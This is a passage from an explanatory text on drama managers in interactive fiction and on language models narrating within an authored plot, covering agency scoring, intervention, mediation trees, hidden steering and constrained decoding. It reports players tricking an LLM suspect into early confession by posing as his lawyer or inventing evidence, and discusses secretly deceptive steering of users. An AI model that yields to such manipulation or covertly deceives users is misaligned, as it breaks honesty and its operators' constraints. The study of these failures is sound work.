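Nelson and Mateas, who had both co-written that paper, argued in their 2008 reply that it had confused variety with agency. A manager that picks one of six stories at random and forces the player through it gives her a different story each time, but her choices still make no difference. A player has agency when acting differently changes the story, but the target method can change the story even when she acts the same way. That could even reduce her sense of agency, since she can't tell whether a new turn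 in the story came from her choice or from the manager's random selection.

Their figures support this reading. With full powers, the target method and the score-maximising search each intervened about 15 times in a story of 16 events, so both controlled almost everything that happened. Roberts and Isbell's survey also fits it. The survey rates search, learned policies and target distributions the same for player autonomy, which depends in each case on how developers implement the method, and rates only target distributions as good for replaying.

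Nelson and Mateas remedied this by including agency in the score. Their "choices" feature counts how many plot points could have come next at each stage, given the constraints and the manager's causes and denials. When they raised its weight from 15% of the total to 50%, both systems dropped to about five interventions per story.

The weight given to choices can change which story scores higher, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tightly controlled story scores 0.9 for its plot and 0.2 for choices, while a looser one scores 0.7 and 0.8. With a weight of 15% on choices, the controlled story scores higher overall, 0.795 to 0.715. With a weight of 50%, the looser one does, 0.75 to 0.55. The two tie at 25%, and above that weight the author accepts a weaker plot to give the player more freedom.

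On agency, Nelson and Mateas have the better argument. Maximising a score need not force one story on everyone if the score properly reflects what makes an interactive story good. But a score that doesn't may still force one. In 2005 they warned that a manager without the choices feature would turn the story into a single line. They included the feature with a weight of 15%, but the manager still took control of the story. Only an experiment revealed that the weight was too low.

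Counting interventions is also a crude way to measure freedom, because one denial can close a whole subplot while five hints may change nothing. The choices feature is crude too, since it scores six trivial choices above two important ones. Weyhrauch's alternative, "options", counts the meaningful goals the player could be pursuing, such as asking a character about a new will. This is closer to what players care about, but the story's author has to identify the goals by hand, and *Tea for Three* had twelve.

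Target distributions still make sense when variety is the aim. Nelson and Mateas mention guided museum tours, where a manager should spread visitors between rooms to avoid crowding, and training exercises that must cover a certain range of situations. Authors can also describe the target by supplying a few model stories, an approach Roberts, Bhat and colleagues (2007) developed in *Authorial Idioms for Target Distributions in TTD-MDPs*. Nelson and Mateas consider this worse for agency, because the manager pushes each player towards one of those stories.

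### What happened with real players

All these results came from simulated players and show only that the managers could raise a score. In *Drama Management and Player Modeling for Interactive Fiction Games*, Sharma, Ontañón and colleagues tested a manager called C-DraGer on human players. They rebuilt part of *Anchorhead* so that players chose actions from a numbered list. Twenty-two people played it twice, once with the manager and once without, and half of them had the manager the first time.

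C-DraGer searches five steps ahead and assumes that a hint doubles the chance of an action. It also tries to account for the player's tastes. After each game, players rate the plot points they encountered. The manager compares a new player's behaviour with that of earlier players and predicts from their ratings what she will enjoy. It then scores a possible future as c × p + (1 − c) × a, where p is the player's predicted interest, a is the score under the author's rules, and c is the manager's confidence in its prediction.

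The nine participants with little or no gaming experience benefited most. Several got lost without the manager, and one asked whether he could quit. Another assumed the manager's hints were part of the ordinary game and realised how much they had helped only when he played without them. Experienced players found some hints too obvious. One player tried to repeat the action that had led to his first ending during his second game and found that the manager had blocked it. He felt manipulated and said he would play such games again "if there are no deniers".

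Denial, the action that can support a guarantee, also annoyed one player most, although he noticed it only because he knew what should have happened. A first-time player might well have mistaken it for a dead end.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the manager improved the experience overall, but their evidence is thin. It consists mainly of interviews and observations, and before the interviews they told participants which game had used the manager. Their predictions of players' tastes were also weak. Most measures of how people played had almost no correlation with what they liked, and the best one, a record of the manager's actions, had a correlation of only 0.26.

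The other test with people used *EMPath*, the game with the dropped notes. The player has to find a candle and a magic talisman to escape a 25-room dungeon in the style of *Zelda*. Sullivan and colleagues reported preliminary signs that the manager improved the experience. Chen wrote in *Inventing the Future of AI for Games* in 2009 that more than 100 people had tested the game, but that it is hard to get significant results from games small enough for a research project. Players may not get lost enough in a 25-room dungeon for the manager to make much difference.

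### When the score leaves something out

*EMPath* revealed a gap in the scoring method. None of the features developed for earlier stories measured story density, the number of plot points in a given time, so a story could score well even if the player walked through ten empty rooms between events. *EMPath* added a story density feature to its evaluation function, which required giving the manager a rough map so that it could estimate how far the player would walk.

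C-DraGer had a similar gap. One player enjoyed solving a puzzle and rated it highly, so the manager steered a similar player towards it and gave him hints. The second player found the puzzle dull. The manager had recorded that people liked the puzzle, but not that they liked solving it for themselves.

A drama manager will give up any amount of a quality missing from its score for a small gain in one the score includes. Suppose the school mystery's score rewards suspense and well-prepared surprises but doesn't account for how a lonely child might feel. The coach's lift followed by his secret is suspenseful and well prepared, so the manager may steer players towards that sequence, even though an editor would reject it.

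Adding a penalty for harm helps, but in a weighted sum other gains can still offset it. If a harmful scene lowers the score by a full point, a one-in-twenty chance of it lowers the expected score by only 0.05, which a slightly more exciting plot can offset. An author who wants to rule the scene out should forbid it with a fixed rule and let the manager maximise the score with the remaining actions.

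A rule like that can cover only events on the author's list. Nelson and Mateas note that if a player wanders for a long time without triggering a plot point, the manager's model of the story doesn't change, so the manager does nothing. They suggest adding a "lull in action" plot point to trigger a response. The manager would also do nothing when a child tells the caretaker that her father hit her, unless somebody has made that a plot point too.

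## When the user leaves the plan

A drama manager plans around the events on its author's list, but a player can at any moment do something that makes the plan impossible. Riedl and Bulitko call the task of noticing and handling such actions the boundary problem. Their example is a player who kills a character who has an important part later in the story.

A short story about a bank robbery, used to test a system called Mimesis, shows the difficulty. The player is Sam, a night guard with a gun and a key to the vault. The author wants the bank's owner to come in after hours, fetch a second key from his office, open the vault and take out the gold. Sam should then realise this is a theft and shoot him. But a player who distrusts the owner from the start might shoot him as he walks through the door.

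### Which actions break a plan

Most of what Sam might do is harmless to the story. He can make coffee or wander round the lobby, and the robbery will go ahead. To pick out the actions that matter, the software stores the story as a plan containing causal links. Each link records that a step s₁ makes a condition e true and that a later step s₂ needs it. An action breaks the plan if it makes e false between s₁ and s₂.

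| What must stay true | Until | How the player could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The second key is in the office | The owner picks it up | Take the key first |
| The vault is locked | The owner unlocks it | Open it with Sam's key |
| The gold is in the vault | The owner takes it | Move the gold |
| The owner is alive | He has the gold | Shoot him |

The same shot can therefore wreck the story or complete it, depending on when the player fires.

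### Making the shot fail

Mimesis, which R. Michael Young and his colleagues developed, can stop the shot from working. Roberts and Isbell explain that every character in Mimesis, including the player's, needs permission from a part of the software called the mediator before an action takes effect. For each action, the author supplies "failure modes", which are similar actions with harmless results. A shot, for example, can miss or the gun can jam. If the gun jams, the player pulls the trigger, hears a click and watches the owner walk on to his office.

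This response is called intervention. It resembles a shield that replaces an agent's chosen action with a permitted one, except that the software overrides a person without telling her. The guarantee is just as firm, since the owner survives every shot as long as the author has supplied a suitable way for it to fail. But a player who believes that her gun jammed once may not believe it when the gun keeps jamming.

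Arinbjarnar and colleagues give another example, in which the control dial of a nuclear reactor jams briefly so that the player can't push the reactor to unsafe levels. They describe the aim of Mimesis as giving its user "the illusion of complete freedom".

### Letting the shot stand

The alternative is accommodation, in which the software lets the player's action stand and plans a new route to the ending. If Sam opens the vault early, the owner finds it open. If Sam takes the second key, the owner has to get it from him.

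The early shot is harder to accommodate. The author's ending requires the owner to have the gold before he dies, so Mimesis has to intervene. An author can leave the player more freedom by requiring fewer details. If the ending called for "the thief" to have the gold, a crooked deputy manager could take over the role. Riedl and Bulitko suggest this kind of recasting for characters the player kills.

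Riedl, Stern and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic Experience Management in Virtual Worlds for Entertainment, Education, and Training*, took accommodation much further. Their Automated Story Director never tries to block the player. In its version of *Little Red Riding Hood*, the player is the hunter, who is supposed to kill the Wolf after it has swallowed Red and Granny. The story's author marks Red being eaten and Granny being eaten as "islands", situations the story should pass through. If the player shoots the Wolf on sight, the software tries four repairs in order and stops at the first that works.

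1. It keeps the planned events and looks for a way to restore the broken condition. For example, a fairy can resurrect the Wolf.
2. It removes the events that depended on that condition, keeps the islands and looks for another way to reach them. A monster called Grendel can eat Red and Granny instead.
3. It also removes the islands that depended on the condition.
4. It discards the whole plan and takes a new ending, with new islands, from a list that the author has ranked.

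If all four fail, the software stops managing the story and leaves the characters to act on their own. The first two repairs still lead to Red being eaten, the third may not, and an unmanaged story gives the author no guarantee about the plot. A publisher who needed a guarantee would have to end the session once all four had failed.

The computer-controlled characters have less freedom than the player. As long as the plan requires the Wolf to be alive, the software does not let them kill it. Riedl and colleagues allow only the player to disrupt the plan.

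That right is worth less than it seems, because the software can accept an action and then cancel its purpose. A player in the hunter's role may shoot the Wolf to keep Red and Granny safe, but the software then brings the Wolf back to life so that it can still eat them. On Mateas's definition, agency comes from effects that relate to the player's intention, so that player may feel no more agency than one whose gun jammed.

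This persistence is more useful in training, because a trainee who could avoid every difficult situation would get no practice in handling one. Riedl and colleagues used the same software in IN-TALE, a simulation in which a soldier plays a captain keeping order in a foreign marketplace. Arinbjarnar and colleagues note that the problematic events always occur, whatever the user does.

### Heading off the shot

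The software can also act before the player does. Brian Magerko and John Laird designed their Interactive Drama Architecture (IDA) to predict trouble and steer the player away from it. *AI Characters and Directors for Interactive Computer Games* (Magerko, Laird and colleagues, 2004) describes a game built this way, *Haunt 2*. The player is the ghost of a murdered guest at a bed and breakfast and must identify the killer.

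The game's director tracks what the player has probably learned and periodically simulates what a player with that knowledge would do next. To lure another character to her body in the library, for example, the player has to know that the body and the library exist and that the body is in the library. If she is missing any of these facts, the simulated player wanders until time runs out. The director then gives the characters instructions that should get the story moving again. It can also send the two speakers in the opening conversation to the player if she hasn't come across it within two minutes.

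In the bank, a director that predicted the early shot could have a colleague call Sam to the back door before the owner arrived. If the prediction is wrong, the director needs another response. Roberts and Isbell describe how IDA would handle a player who fires at a character needed near the end. The director can order that character to avoid being killed, without specifying how, or it can make the pistol jam. Prediction may make the jam less common, but the guarantee still depends on the jam.

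| System | When it responds | What happens to the early shot |
|---|---|---|
| Mimesis | When the player tries to act | It fails, unless a new plan can absorb it |
| Automated Story Director | After the action has changed the world | It kills the character, and the story adapts |
| IDA | Before the action, if it predicts one | The player is somewhere else, or the shot fails |

*Haunt 2* avoids much of the problem by limiting what the player can do. The player is a ghost who can pass through walls but can't pick up objects or talk, and so can't fire a gun. Arinbjarnar and colleagues point out that being a ghost explains the player's lack of freedom. The school mystery can use the same approach, because nobody expects a pupil investigating a missing cup to have a gun.

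### A tree of replacement stories

Planning can take an unpredictable amount of time, and a player who has just shot the Wolf won't wait for it, so the Automated Story Director plans before the game starts. It finds every point where a player could break the author's preferred story and prepares a replacement story that runs from that point to an ending. It then does the same for each replacement. The result is called a narrative mediation tree.

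Even one kind of action can need several branches. The Wolf may eat Red and Granny in either order, so the story needs a different continuation depending on whether the player shoots the Wolf before it has eaten anyone, after it has eaten only Red, or after it has eaten only Granny.

The tree grows quickly. If a player can break each story in ten ways, the software needs 10 replacements for the first departure, 100 for the second and a million for the sixth. The software may never finish building the tree, because a repair can let the player break the story in the same way again. For example, if the player shoots the Wolf and the fairy revives it, the player can shoot it again.

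Secret failures keep the tree small, because when the gun jams, the original plan survives and needs no replacement. If the software makes seven of the ten actions fail, the sixth level contains 729 stories instead of a million. Jams also protect characters the plot can't replace. Riedl and colleagues limit the depth of the tree instead of blocking the player. They use a simple model of the player to decide which parts to complete, so the software is less prepared for players who do something unusual several times.

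The tree exists before anyone plays, so a publisher could search it for forbidden sequences, such as the coach's lift followed by his secret. That check would not help a player who went beyond the prepared stories.

### What the proof about these trees establishes

Researchers working on this method proved that for any branching story graph without loops, there is a mediation tree that can produce all the same stories.

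The proof gives a procedure for building one. Wherever several arrows lead to the same page, the procedure copies that page and everything after it, so that each copy has only one route leading to it. It then joins pages into longer stories. At each choice, one option continues the expected story, and the others become departures from it. For the 31-page mystery, the copying step would produce the full tree of 88,573 pages, so the proof shows that the conversion is possible but not that it is practical.

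Each method allows some stories that the other doesn't, so Roberts and Isbell aren't quite right to summarise the result by calling the two equally powerful. In a mediation tree, the player may act while other characters are acting, whereas in a branching graph they have to take turns. But a graph with a loop, such as a corridor the player can walk round for ever, allows endless stories, which a mediation tree doesn't.

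The result means that software able to plan a single story from start to finish can, in principle, produce any loop-free branching story. The software still needs a description of every relevant action in the story world, and the proof doesn't show that the planner will find good stories.

### How steering goes wrong

Steering fails most obviously when the player notices someone herding her. Magerko and colleagues imagine a director telling an innkeeper to offer the player a drink when she is on the other side of the room. If the innkeeper abandons the guest he is serving and shouts across to her, she will wonder why, so they want him to finish pouring first. Roberts and Isbell similarly suggest that an author who wants the player to enter a building could make her curious with noises from inside, because pushing her towards the door is too obvious. Neither example comes from a test with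 players, but Riedl recounts in *A Comparison of Interactive Narrative System Approaches Using Human Improvisational Actors* that the off-stage human director in the bus-station experiment sometimes had to be heavy-handed.

Contrived obstacles also reveal that the system is intervening. Assessing the designs, Roberts and Isbell judge that a player can easily notice Mimesis intervening, while they consider invisibility IDA's greatest strength. They note that nobody had explicitly measured whether IDA made players feel freer.

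A player can also reach a dead end without anyone noticing. The director in *Haunt 2* predicted whether the player was likely to move the story forward, but it couldn't check whether any ending was still possible. Magerko and colleagues planned to add a full search for a possible ending. A shield does this kind of calculation in advance.

If the software misses a change in the world, the story may contradict itself. In the bank, the player might open the vault early and then watch the owner unlock a door that is already open. Such contradictions may bother players less than designers fear. Riedl reports that participants in the bus-station experiment noticed no inconsistencies in the actors' behaviour, although outside observers were acutely aware of them.

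Sometimes the plan works but the story stops making sense. When the fairy revives the Wolf, every later event is possible again, and Red can be eaten and rescued as the author wanted. But the player has just seen a fairy bring a killer back to life for no apparent reason. The plan is still sound, because a sound plan requires only that each event has the conditions it needs, and the revival needs only the fairy's power to resurrect.

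Fisher, Siler and Ware address this in *Intelligent De-Escalation Training via Emotion-Inspired Narrative Planning*, which describes a virtual-reality system for training police officers to calm tense situations. Their software generates every possible story and then removes the less believable actions by other characters. They also want bad endings to occur only when the trainee's mistakes make them possible. A trainee who did everything right and still saw someone get hurt might learn the wrong lesson.

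### Can steering be believable?

Riedl tested whether these failures come from steering itself or from the limits of software. He hired professional actors to improvise a murder mystery in which a detective questioned three suspects. In some scenes nobody guided the actors. In others, if five minutes passed without a new fact emerging, a director froze the scene and whispered a new fact to a suspect, who had to work it into the performance.

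Viewers then watched films of the scenes. Riedl concluded that ideal versions of the two approaches should be nearly indistinguishable in how believable the characters are and how coherent the story is. He also thought steering might help when a story has to include particular events. Without guidance, the detective named the right culprit in three of six scenes.

The study had only three guided scenes, and the actor playing the detective knew when the director had stepped in. The steering was also gentle. The director gave the suspects something to say and never stopped the detective from doing anything, so the result offers little reassurance about interventions that block a user's action, such as making a gun jam.

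Adams (2013) argues in *Resolutions to Some Problems in Interactive Storytelling* that the apparent conflict between a player's freedom and a coherent story arises from faulty assumptions, many of them unstated. One assumption worth questioning is that software must preserve the story whatever the player does. Someone who agrees to play a night guard and then shoots everyone who enters the bank has arguably chosen a short, silly story, and the game could let her have it. This is reasonable for entertainment, but it doesn't help when a training exercise has to cover a particular situation, or when the replacement story might harm a child.

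### Steering that the player doesn't see

Drama-management researchers generally want players not to notice the steering. Roberts and Isbell list invisibility as one of ten desirable qualities and define it as not appearing "overly manipulative to the player". Riedl and Bulitko go further and say that users should be unaware that the manager exists. Roberts and Isbell's group also borrowed techniques from the psychology of persuasion, which can make a player want to do what the author has planned. In the school mystery, the caretaker might do the player a favour before asking her to look behind the boiler.

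Outside games, people often demand that AI systems be open about influencing them. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A jammed gun in a bank robbery story falls far below that threshold. But few people would defend an assistant that secretly blocked a user's attempt to cancel a subscription and blamed a technical fault.

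The best defence of hidden steering in games is that players consent to it. Someone who starts a mystery expects an author to have arranged the clues and may not want to know how. The manager also steers towards a good story, which the player wants, and the consequences mostly stay inside the fiction.

 

Consent to surprises in a story doesn't extend to being steered towards buying the next chapter, playing past bedtime or changing one's politics. A thirteen-year-old may not realise that there is any steering to agree to. The argument from consent also fails when the user stops playing. A child who begins to tell the caretaker about her father has left the plan, and a manager designed to head off departures might have the caretaker change the subject to the missing keys. The software has to stop steering and treat what she typed as real.

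A publisher can tell players at the start that the app guides the plot and sometimes prevents actions, but keep individual interventions hidden to avoid spoiling the story. For anything with consequences outside the story, such as a purchase or a request for help, the app should state plainly what it will and won't do. Some players will still object, as one of C-DraGer's testers did when the system blocked him.

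## Language models writing within an authored plot

The drama managers described so far choose among prewritten scenes. The publisher of the mystery app could instead keep the author's list of events and have a language model write the sentences. The caretaker could then answer far more questions than the forty written answers cover, and the author would have much less to write.

The publisher could still guarantee which events are possible, as long as ordinary software controls them. If the program contains no event in which somebody gets hurt, nothing a player types can add one. But the publisher could no longer vouch for the text a child reads, because no editor would have read it first.

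The model can also describe an event that the software has no record of, like the caretaker's fall from the gymnasium roof. The guarantee about events therefore covers only what the software records, such as which clues count as found and which ending plays. The designs below differ mainly in how they keep the model's text consistent with that record.

### Putting the script in the prompt

The simplest method is to tell the model to follow a script. *OPEN-THEATRE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for such dramas. The scriptwriter divides the story into scenes and gives each one a setting, a motivation for every character and a list of events that should happen. In a script based on the anime *Detective Conan*, a typhoon traps the characters in a station waiting room, and the next scene begins once all the listed events have happened. One model can play all the characters,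 or a "director" model can instruct several "actor" models.

*Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, explains how such a system follows the plot. The system keeps a list of plot objectives, each marked true or false. The director reads the script, which the actors never see, and gives an actor a motivation for its next line. If the player wanders off the subject, the characters try to guide her back to the plot. Every five steps, the director can also revise the plot to suit her, but only by changing one unfinished objective or adding one, because without a limit the model tended to introduce plots unrelated to the original.

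The model that runs the scene also marks objectives as complete. If it wrongly marks the coach's confession as complete, no other part of the system corrects the error, so even the record of events may be wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested three arrangements with simulated players, whose personalities ranged from cooperative to aggressive, and had GPT-4o score the transcripts from 1 to 5. With the toolkit's memory system on, a single model playing every character scored 4.6 for keeping to the plot and took 17 seconds per turn. A director with separate actors scored 4.0 and took 41 seconds, though its characters were more consistent. A director with one shared actor fell between the two on both measures. These averages are of limited use to a publisher, because a drama that scores 4.6 could still contain a terrible line.

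A more detailed prompt may not make much difference to players. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (Figueiredo and Elumeze, 2025) compared two versions of a spoken detective game in which players question two murder suspects and report to a senior detective, all played by GPT-4o. One version had a prompt with detailed histories, personalities and rules of behaviour, and the other had only short descriptions of the roles. Ten people played both versions and answered 28 questions after each. None of the answers differed reliably between the versions after correction for the number of comparisons. Overall, the answers averaged 4.28 out of 5 for the detailed prompt and 4.07 for the short one.

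A study of ten people can reliably detect only a large difference, so smaller ones may well exist. The questions were about the players' experience, so the answers might not reveal a benefit the publisher would want. For example, a tight prompt could halve the number of rule-breaking replies without players noticing.

In a follow-up without human players, Figueiredo and Elumeze compared the tight prompt with a more structured version that retrieved relevant facts and rules for each reply. GPT-4o rated the senior detective as steadier with the extra structure, but one of the suspects as less varied and less believable. An author might therefore want stricter control over a character who explains the case than over a suspect who lies about it.

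### Keeping secrets away from the model

A model can't leak a secret that it has never received. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (Rahmati and Zhao, 2026) describes a game built on this principle. The player questions a kidnapping suspect called Adrian Gale. The game's author stores the story as a tree of clues, and a clue becomes available only after the player has found the one above it. Three language models handle each question.

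1. An analysis model picks the available clue that best matches the question, or none.
2. A dialogue model receives the question and the chosen clue, and writes the suspect's reply.
3. A detection model checks whether the reply clearly conveyed the clue. If it did, the software marks the clue as found and makes the ones below it available.

The player sees the clues on a board and breaks the suspect's alibi by pairing two that contradict each other. Ordinary code then plays a passage written by the author and moves the story to its next phase. The suspect confesses only after the fourth phase.

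Thirty-three people played both this version and one in which a single model had the story in its prompt. With the single model, ten of them got a confession too early. One player invented a GPS tracker as evidence, and another pretended to be the suspect's lawyer and advised him to confess. In the version with the tree, nobody got a confession. The share of replies with serious errors, mostly invented alibis and false leads, was 17.8% with the single model and 6.3% with the tree.

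The lock on the confession is stronger evidence for narrowing than the lower error rate, because the code would hold however persuasive the player was. But the lock controls only the phase of the game. It didn't prevent the dialogue model from making up the words "I did it", although the model never did so in 33 sessions. No player earned the confession within the 20 minutes. The best players found three contradictions and nine found none, so the study doesn't show how the ending works in play. The two versions also had different story details, and only one had the board, which may have encouraged players to investigate instead of trying to trick the model.

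The most common complaint about the tree was that the suspect volunteered information unnaturally. Once the analysis model picked a clue, the dialogue model had to reveal it in that reply, even if the question barely touched on it.

### A world that changes only by rule

Software can also keep a record of the whole story world and let the model change it only through defined operations. In *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026) store the world as facts, such as "the Wolf is alive". Each operation lists the facts it requires, adds and removes. Shooting the Wolf might require that the hunter has a gun and that the Wolf is alive, and would remove the second fact. The software applies an operation only if the required facts hold, so after the shot it would reject an operation that requires the Wolf to be alive.

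When a player's command matches no existing operation, the model writes a new one, including its requirements, and adds it to the list. This weakens the guarantee about the record that would hold if the author had written every operation. In the mystery app, the model could invent "the coach hits the caretaker" and require only that both men are in the gym. The software would accept it because it checks only whether an event is consistent with the current facts, not whether the author would want it.

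Clerc and colleagues compared three managers in another version of *Little Red Riding Hood*, again with the player as the hunter. The open manager accepts new actions and occasionally adds events of its own. The repair manager does the same, but when no operation is possible, it searches for a series of new events that leads to an ending. With the third manager, language models play the other characters, who decide their own actions. Each manager ran 100 sessions with a simulated player. All scores range from 0 to 1.

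| Manager | Author's intent | Player's agency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Open with repair | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Independent characters | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

"Author's intent" combines the share of the author's key scenes that a story reached with the share of the story's events that the author wrote. Every new event therefore lowers the manager's score, even one the author would have liked. Still, the independent characters' score of 0.04 means they almost entirely abandoned the written story. "Agency" is the share of the player's proposals that the manager accepted unchanged, which is a crude measure of how free a person would feel.

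The publisher could disable the creation of new operations. The author would regain control over the record of events, but the game would again have to reject any action nobody had planned for.

Language models could gracefully turn players away from actions that don't fit the plot. One model can compare each action with the author's milestones and decide whether it should succeed, fail or not happen. A narrator model then works that decision into the story. If a player says she is breaking into the head teacher's office, for example, the narrator might have the caretaker come round the corner. This is more natural than telling her "you can't do that", but the first model will sometimes make the wrong decision.

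### How often models lose the plot

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how long language models can keep a story consistent. They turned the plots of 100 films into interactive stories, each with starting facts, ordered plot steps and a list of commitments. A commitment might be that the player stays undercover until somebody exposes her, that a betrayal comes after an alliance, or that the player must obtain a piece of evidence.

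One model narrated the story while another played a difficult but believable character, who might accuse somebody without evidence or try to rush to the end. After every turn, a third model checked that the narrator's reply was consistent with the facts and commitments and that it responded to what the player did. A run ended at the first confirmed conflict, when the story met all its goals, or after 100 turns.

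| Narrator | Average length in turns | Plot steps completed | Runs with a contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% |

GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its stories were still going after 20 turns. Part of its lead may come from advancing the plot slowly. It completed about 0.3% of the plot per turn, compared with 1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and when less happens, there are fewer facts to contradict.

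The test is strict. A run can end because a character stands on a bridge and then in a doorway, an inconsistency most readers would forgive, though they would mind if somebody in a mystery named the culprit too early. The checking seems sound, since three different checking models found contradicted facts in similar shares of GPT-4o-mini's runs (60%, 64% and 67%), and human experts disputed only four of the 100 results they reviewed.

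Difficult players explain only part of the failure. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's stories lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22. Broken commitments fell from 26% of runs to 9%, but contradicted facts fell only from 60% to 56%. With a better memory system, broken commitments fell to 4%, but the share of runs in which the narrator ignored the player's action rose from 13% to 38%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the memory system summarised the player's actions too loosely.

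Newer models will probably keep stories going for longer. A game could also run the checking model before the player sees a reply and have the narrator rewrite any reply that fails. That would catch many contradictions, but players would wait longer, and the publisher would then need to know how many contradictions got through.

### What small error rates add up to

If each turn has an independent chance p of a breach, meaning a reply the publisher promised would never appear, the chance of at least one breach in n turns is

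1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a rate of one breach per thousand turns, the chance of at least one breach in a thousand turns is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The table applies this formula to the mystery app, assuming 50,000 sessions a day with 40 turns each.

| Breaches per turn | Chance in 1,000 turns | Chance in one session | Sessions affected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.99% | 33% | about 16,600 |
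| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3.9% | about 1,960 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.4% | about 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.04% | about 20 |

To limit breaches to one affected session a day, the publisher would need a rate of about one breach in two million turns. Testers would have to read about six million turns without finding a breach to be 95% confident of a rate that low. At the 6.3% error rate of the detective game with the clue tree, more than nine in ten sessions would contain at least one serious error. That rate may be acceptable for false leads but would be intolerable for sexual content.

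The formula fails when breaches cluster. Suppose one player in a hundred tries to make the coach say something vile and succeeds on 10% of turns, while no other player encounters a breach. The average is still one breach per thousand turns, but only about 1% of sessions contain a breach, instead of 3.9%. A child who tries has a 98.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 turns.

Results from the film benchmark also suggest that failures cluster. If GPT-5.2 had faced the same risk of failure on every turn of every story, a 42% survival rate after 20 turns would imply a risk of about 4.2% per turn and an average run of about 23 turns. The actual average was 33 turns, probably because some films were much easier to keep track of than others.

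Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. Once a model has written that the caretaker has a gun, that sentence becomes part of the text it continues from, and the model may well write later that the gun is fired. A fault in the prompt can affect every session at once. If a particular scene reliably leads the model to describe how to pick a lock, thousands of children may read the instructions on the day the scene comes out.

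Independence matters for checking models as well. If the narrator produces one breach per thousand turns and a checker independently misses one breach in a hundred, only one turn in 100,000 contains an undetected breach. But the checker may fail on the same sentences as the narrator, particularly if both are versions of the same model. If it misses half the breaches, the rate is one in 2,000.

### Choosing only from vetted text

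The publisher can again make its promise about words if it lets the model choose sentences but not write them. *Constrained Text Generation with AI*, a blog post by a game programmer, describes how to do this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the software permits only tokens that continue a sentence on an approved list, so the model can't finish any other sentence. With a short list, it is simpler to have the model score every sentence and pick the highest-scoring one.

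The post demonstrates this with GPT-2, a weak early model. It could answer only "Yes", "No", "13" or one of two sentences giving a name. When asked how many quarts are in a gallon, it chose "13", the only number available. No model could have given the right answer, four, from that list. GPT-2 also answered "No" when asked whether Everest is a mountain, which current models would get right.

Unlike in *Façade*, a language model does the matching here, and it may also have drafted the lines. Before the app's release, a model could write 2,000 replies for the caretaker, and an editor could read them in a day or two and delete the bad ones. Software could also filter the replies by the state of the story, so that no character mentions the coach's secret before the player finds the keys. The promise about words then holds for every session, however long it lasts and whoever is playing.

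The approved replies will fit less well than newly written ones, and they can still be as badly timed as the caretaker's line about the boiler room. The post also warns that "Yes" and "No" barely restrict a model. If a child asks whether it was her fault that her father hit her, an approved "Yes" is about the worst thing the caretaker could say.

An author can get more variety from templates, in which the model fills each gap from a short list. A template with three gaps and ten options for each gives 1,000 sentences from 30 fragments. An editor can read the fragments in a minute, but has to read all the sentences to be sure they are safe. Harmless fragments can form a harmful sentence, just as harmless pages in a branching story can form a harmful sequence.

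### Blocking tokens to secure a format

Constrained decoding is the general name for blocking tokens in this way. Developers mostly use it to force a model's output into a format that other software can read. In the mystery app, the model might have to fill in a form with fields for the speaker, the event and the line of dialogue. The software can limit the speaker to the characters in the scene and the event to the author's list. It then gives every token that would break the form a probability of exactly zero, as a mask does for an agent's forbidden actions.

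This guarantees the format, but the contents can still be wrong. The event field might contain "coach confesses" at the wrong moment, and the dialogue field accepts any sentence. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. A man hires a vehicle and gets some hours free, then pays a set price for the first paid hour and a multiple of that price for each later hour. Forced to answer with only a formula, a model produced one that was properly written but wrong. If he hires the vehicle for eight hours, with two free, the first paid hour at $10 and each later hour at $20, the correct price is $110, but the model's formula gives $180.

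Banerjee and colleagues prove that a language model restricted to a short answer, however well trained, can solve only a limited class of problems. If the answer is a single "yes" or "no", the model has to do all its computation in one step. That is almost certainly not enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. In an interactive story, this is the problem of deciding whether the player can still reach the ending from the current page.

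Their remedy is to let the model reason freely first and apply the format only to the final answer. This improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on symbolic reasoning tests.

Later work attributes most of the accuracy loss to the prompt. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six models with freely available weights on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format such as JSON, without enforcing it, lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Enforcing the format by blocking tokens lowered it by a further 1.6 points. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and some improved. But forcing one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, to write its mathematics answers in XML lowered its accuracy by 59 points.

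In the same study, a judging model rated prose 4 to 17 points lower out of 100 when models had to write it in LaTeX, a language for formatting documents, even after the researchers had removed the formatting. Writing the text first and formatting it in a second step recovered most of the loss. The caretaker's lines would probably be better if the model wrote them before filling in the form.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, are more favourable to blocking. They prove that if the reasoning is already fixed and the format permits the correct answer, blocking other tokens can't make that answer less likely. Suppose a model would give the correct answer with probability 0.6, a wrong but readable answer with probability 0.2 and an unreadable one with probability 0.2. If the software blocks the unreadable outputs at the first token, the probability of the correct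 answer rises to 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. In tests on eleven open models, blocking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. The most consistent gains came from using knowledge about the answer, such as permitting only four letters when the answer must have four.

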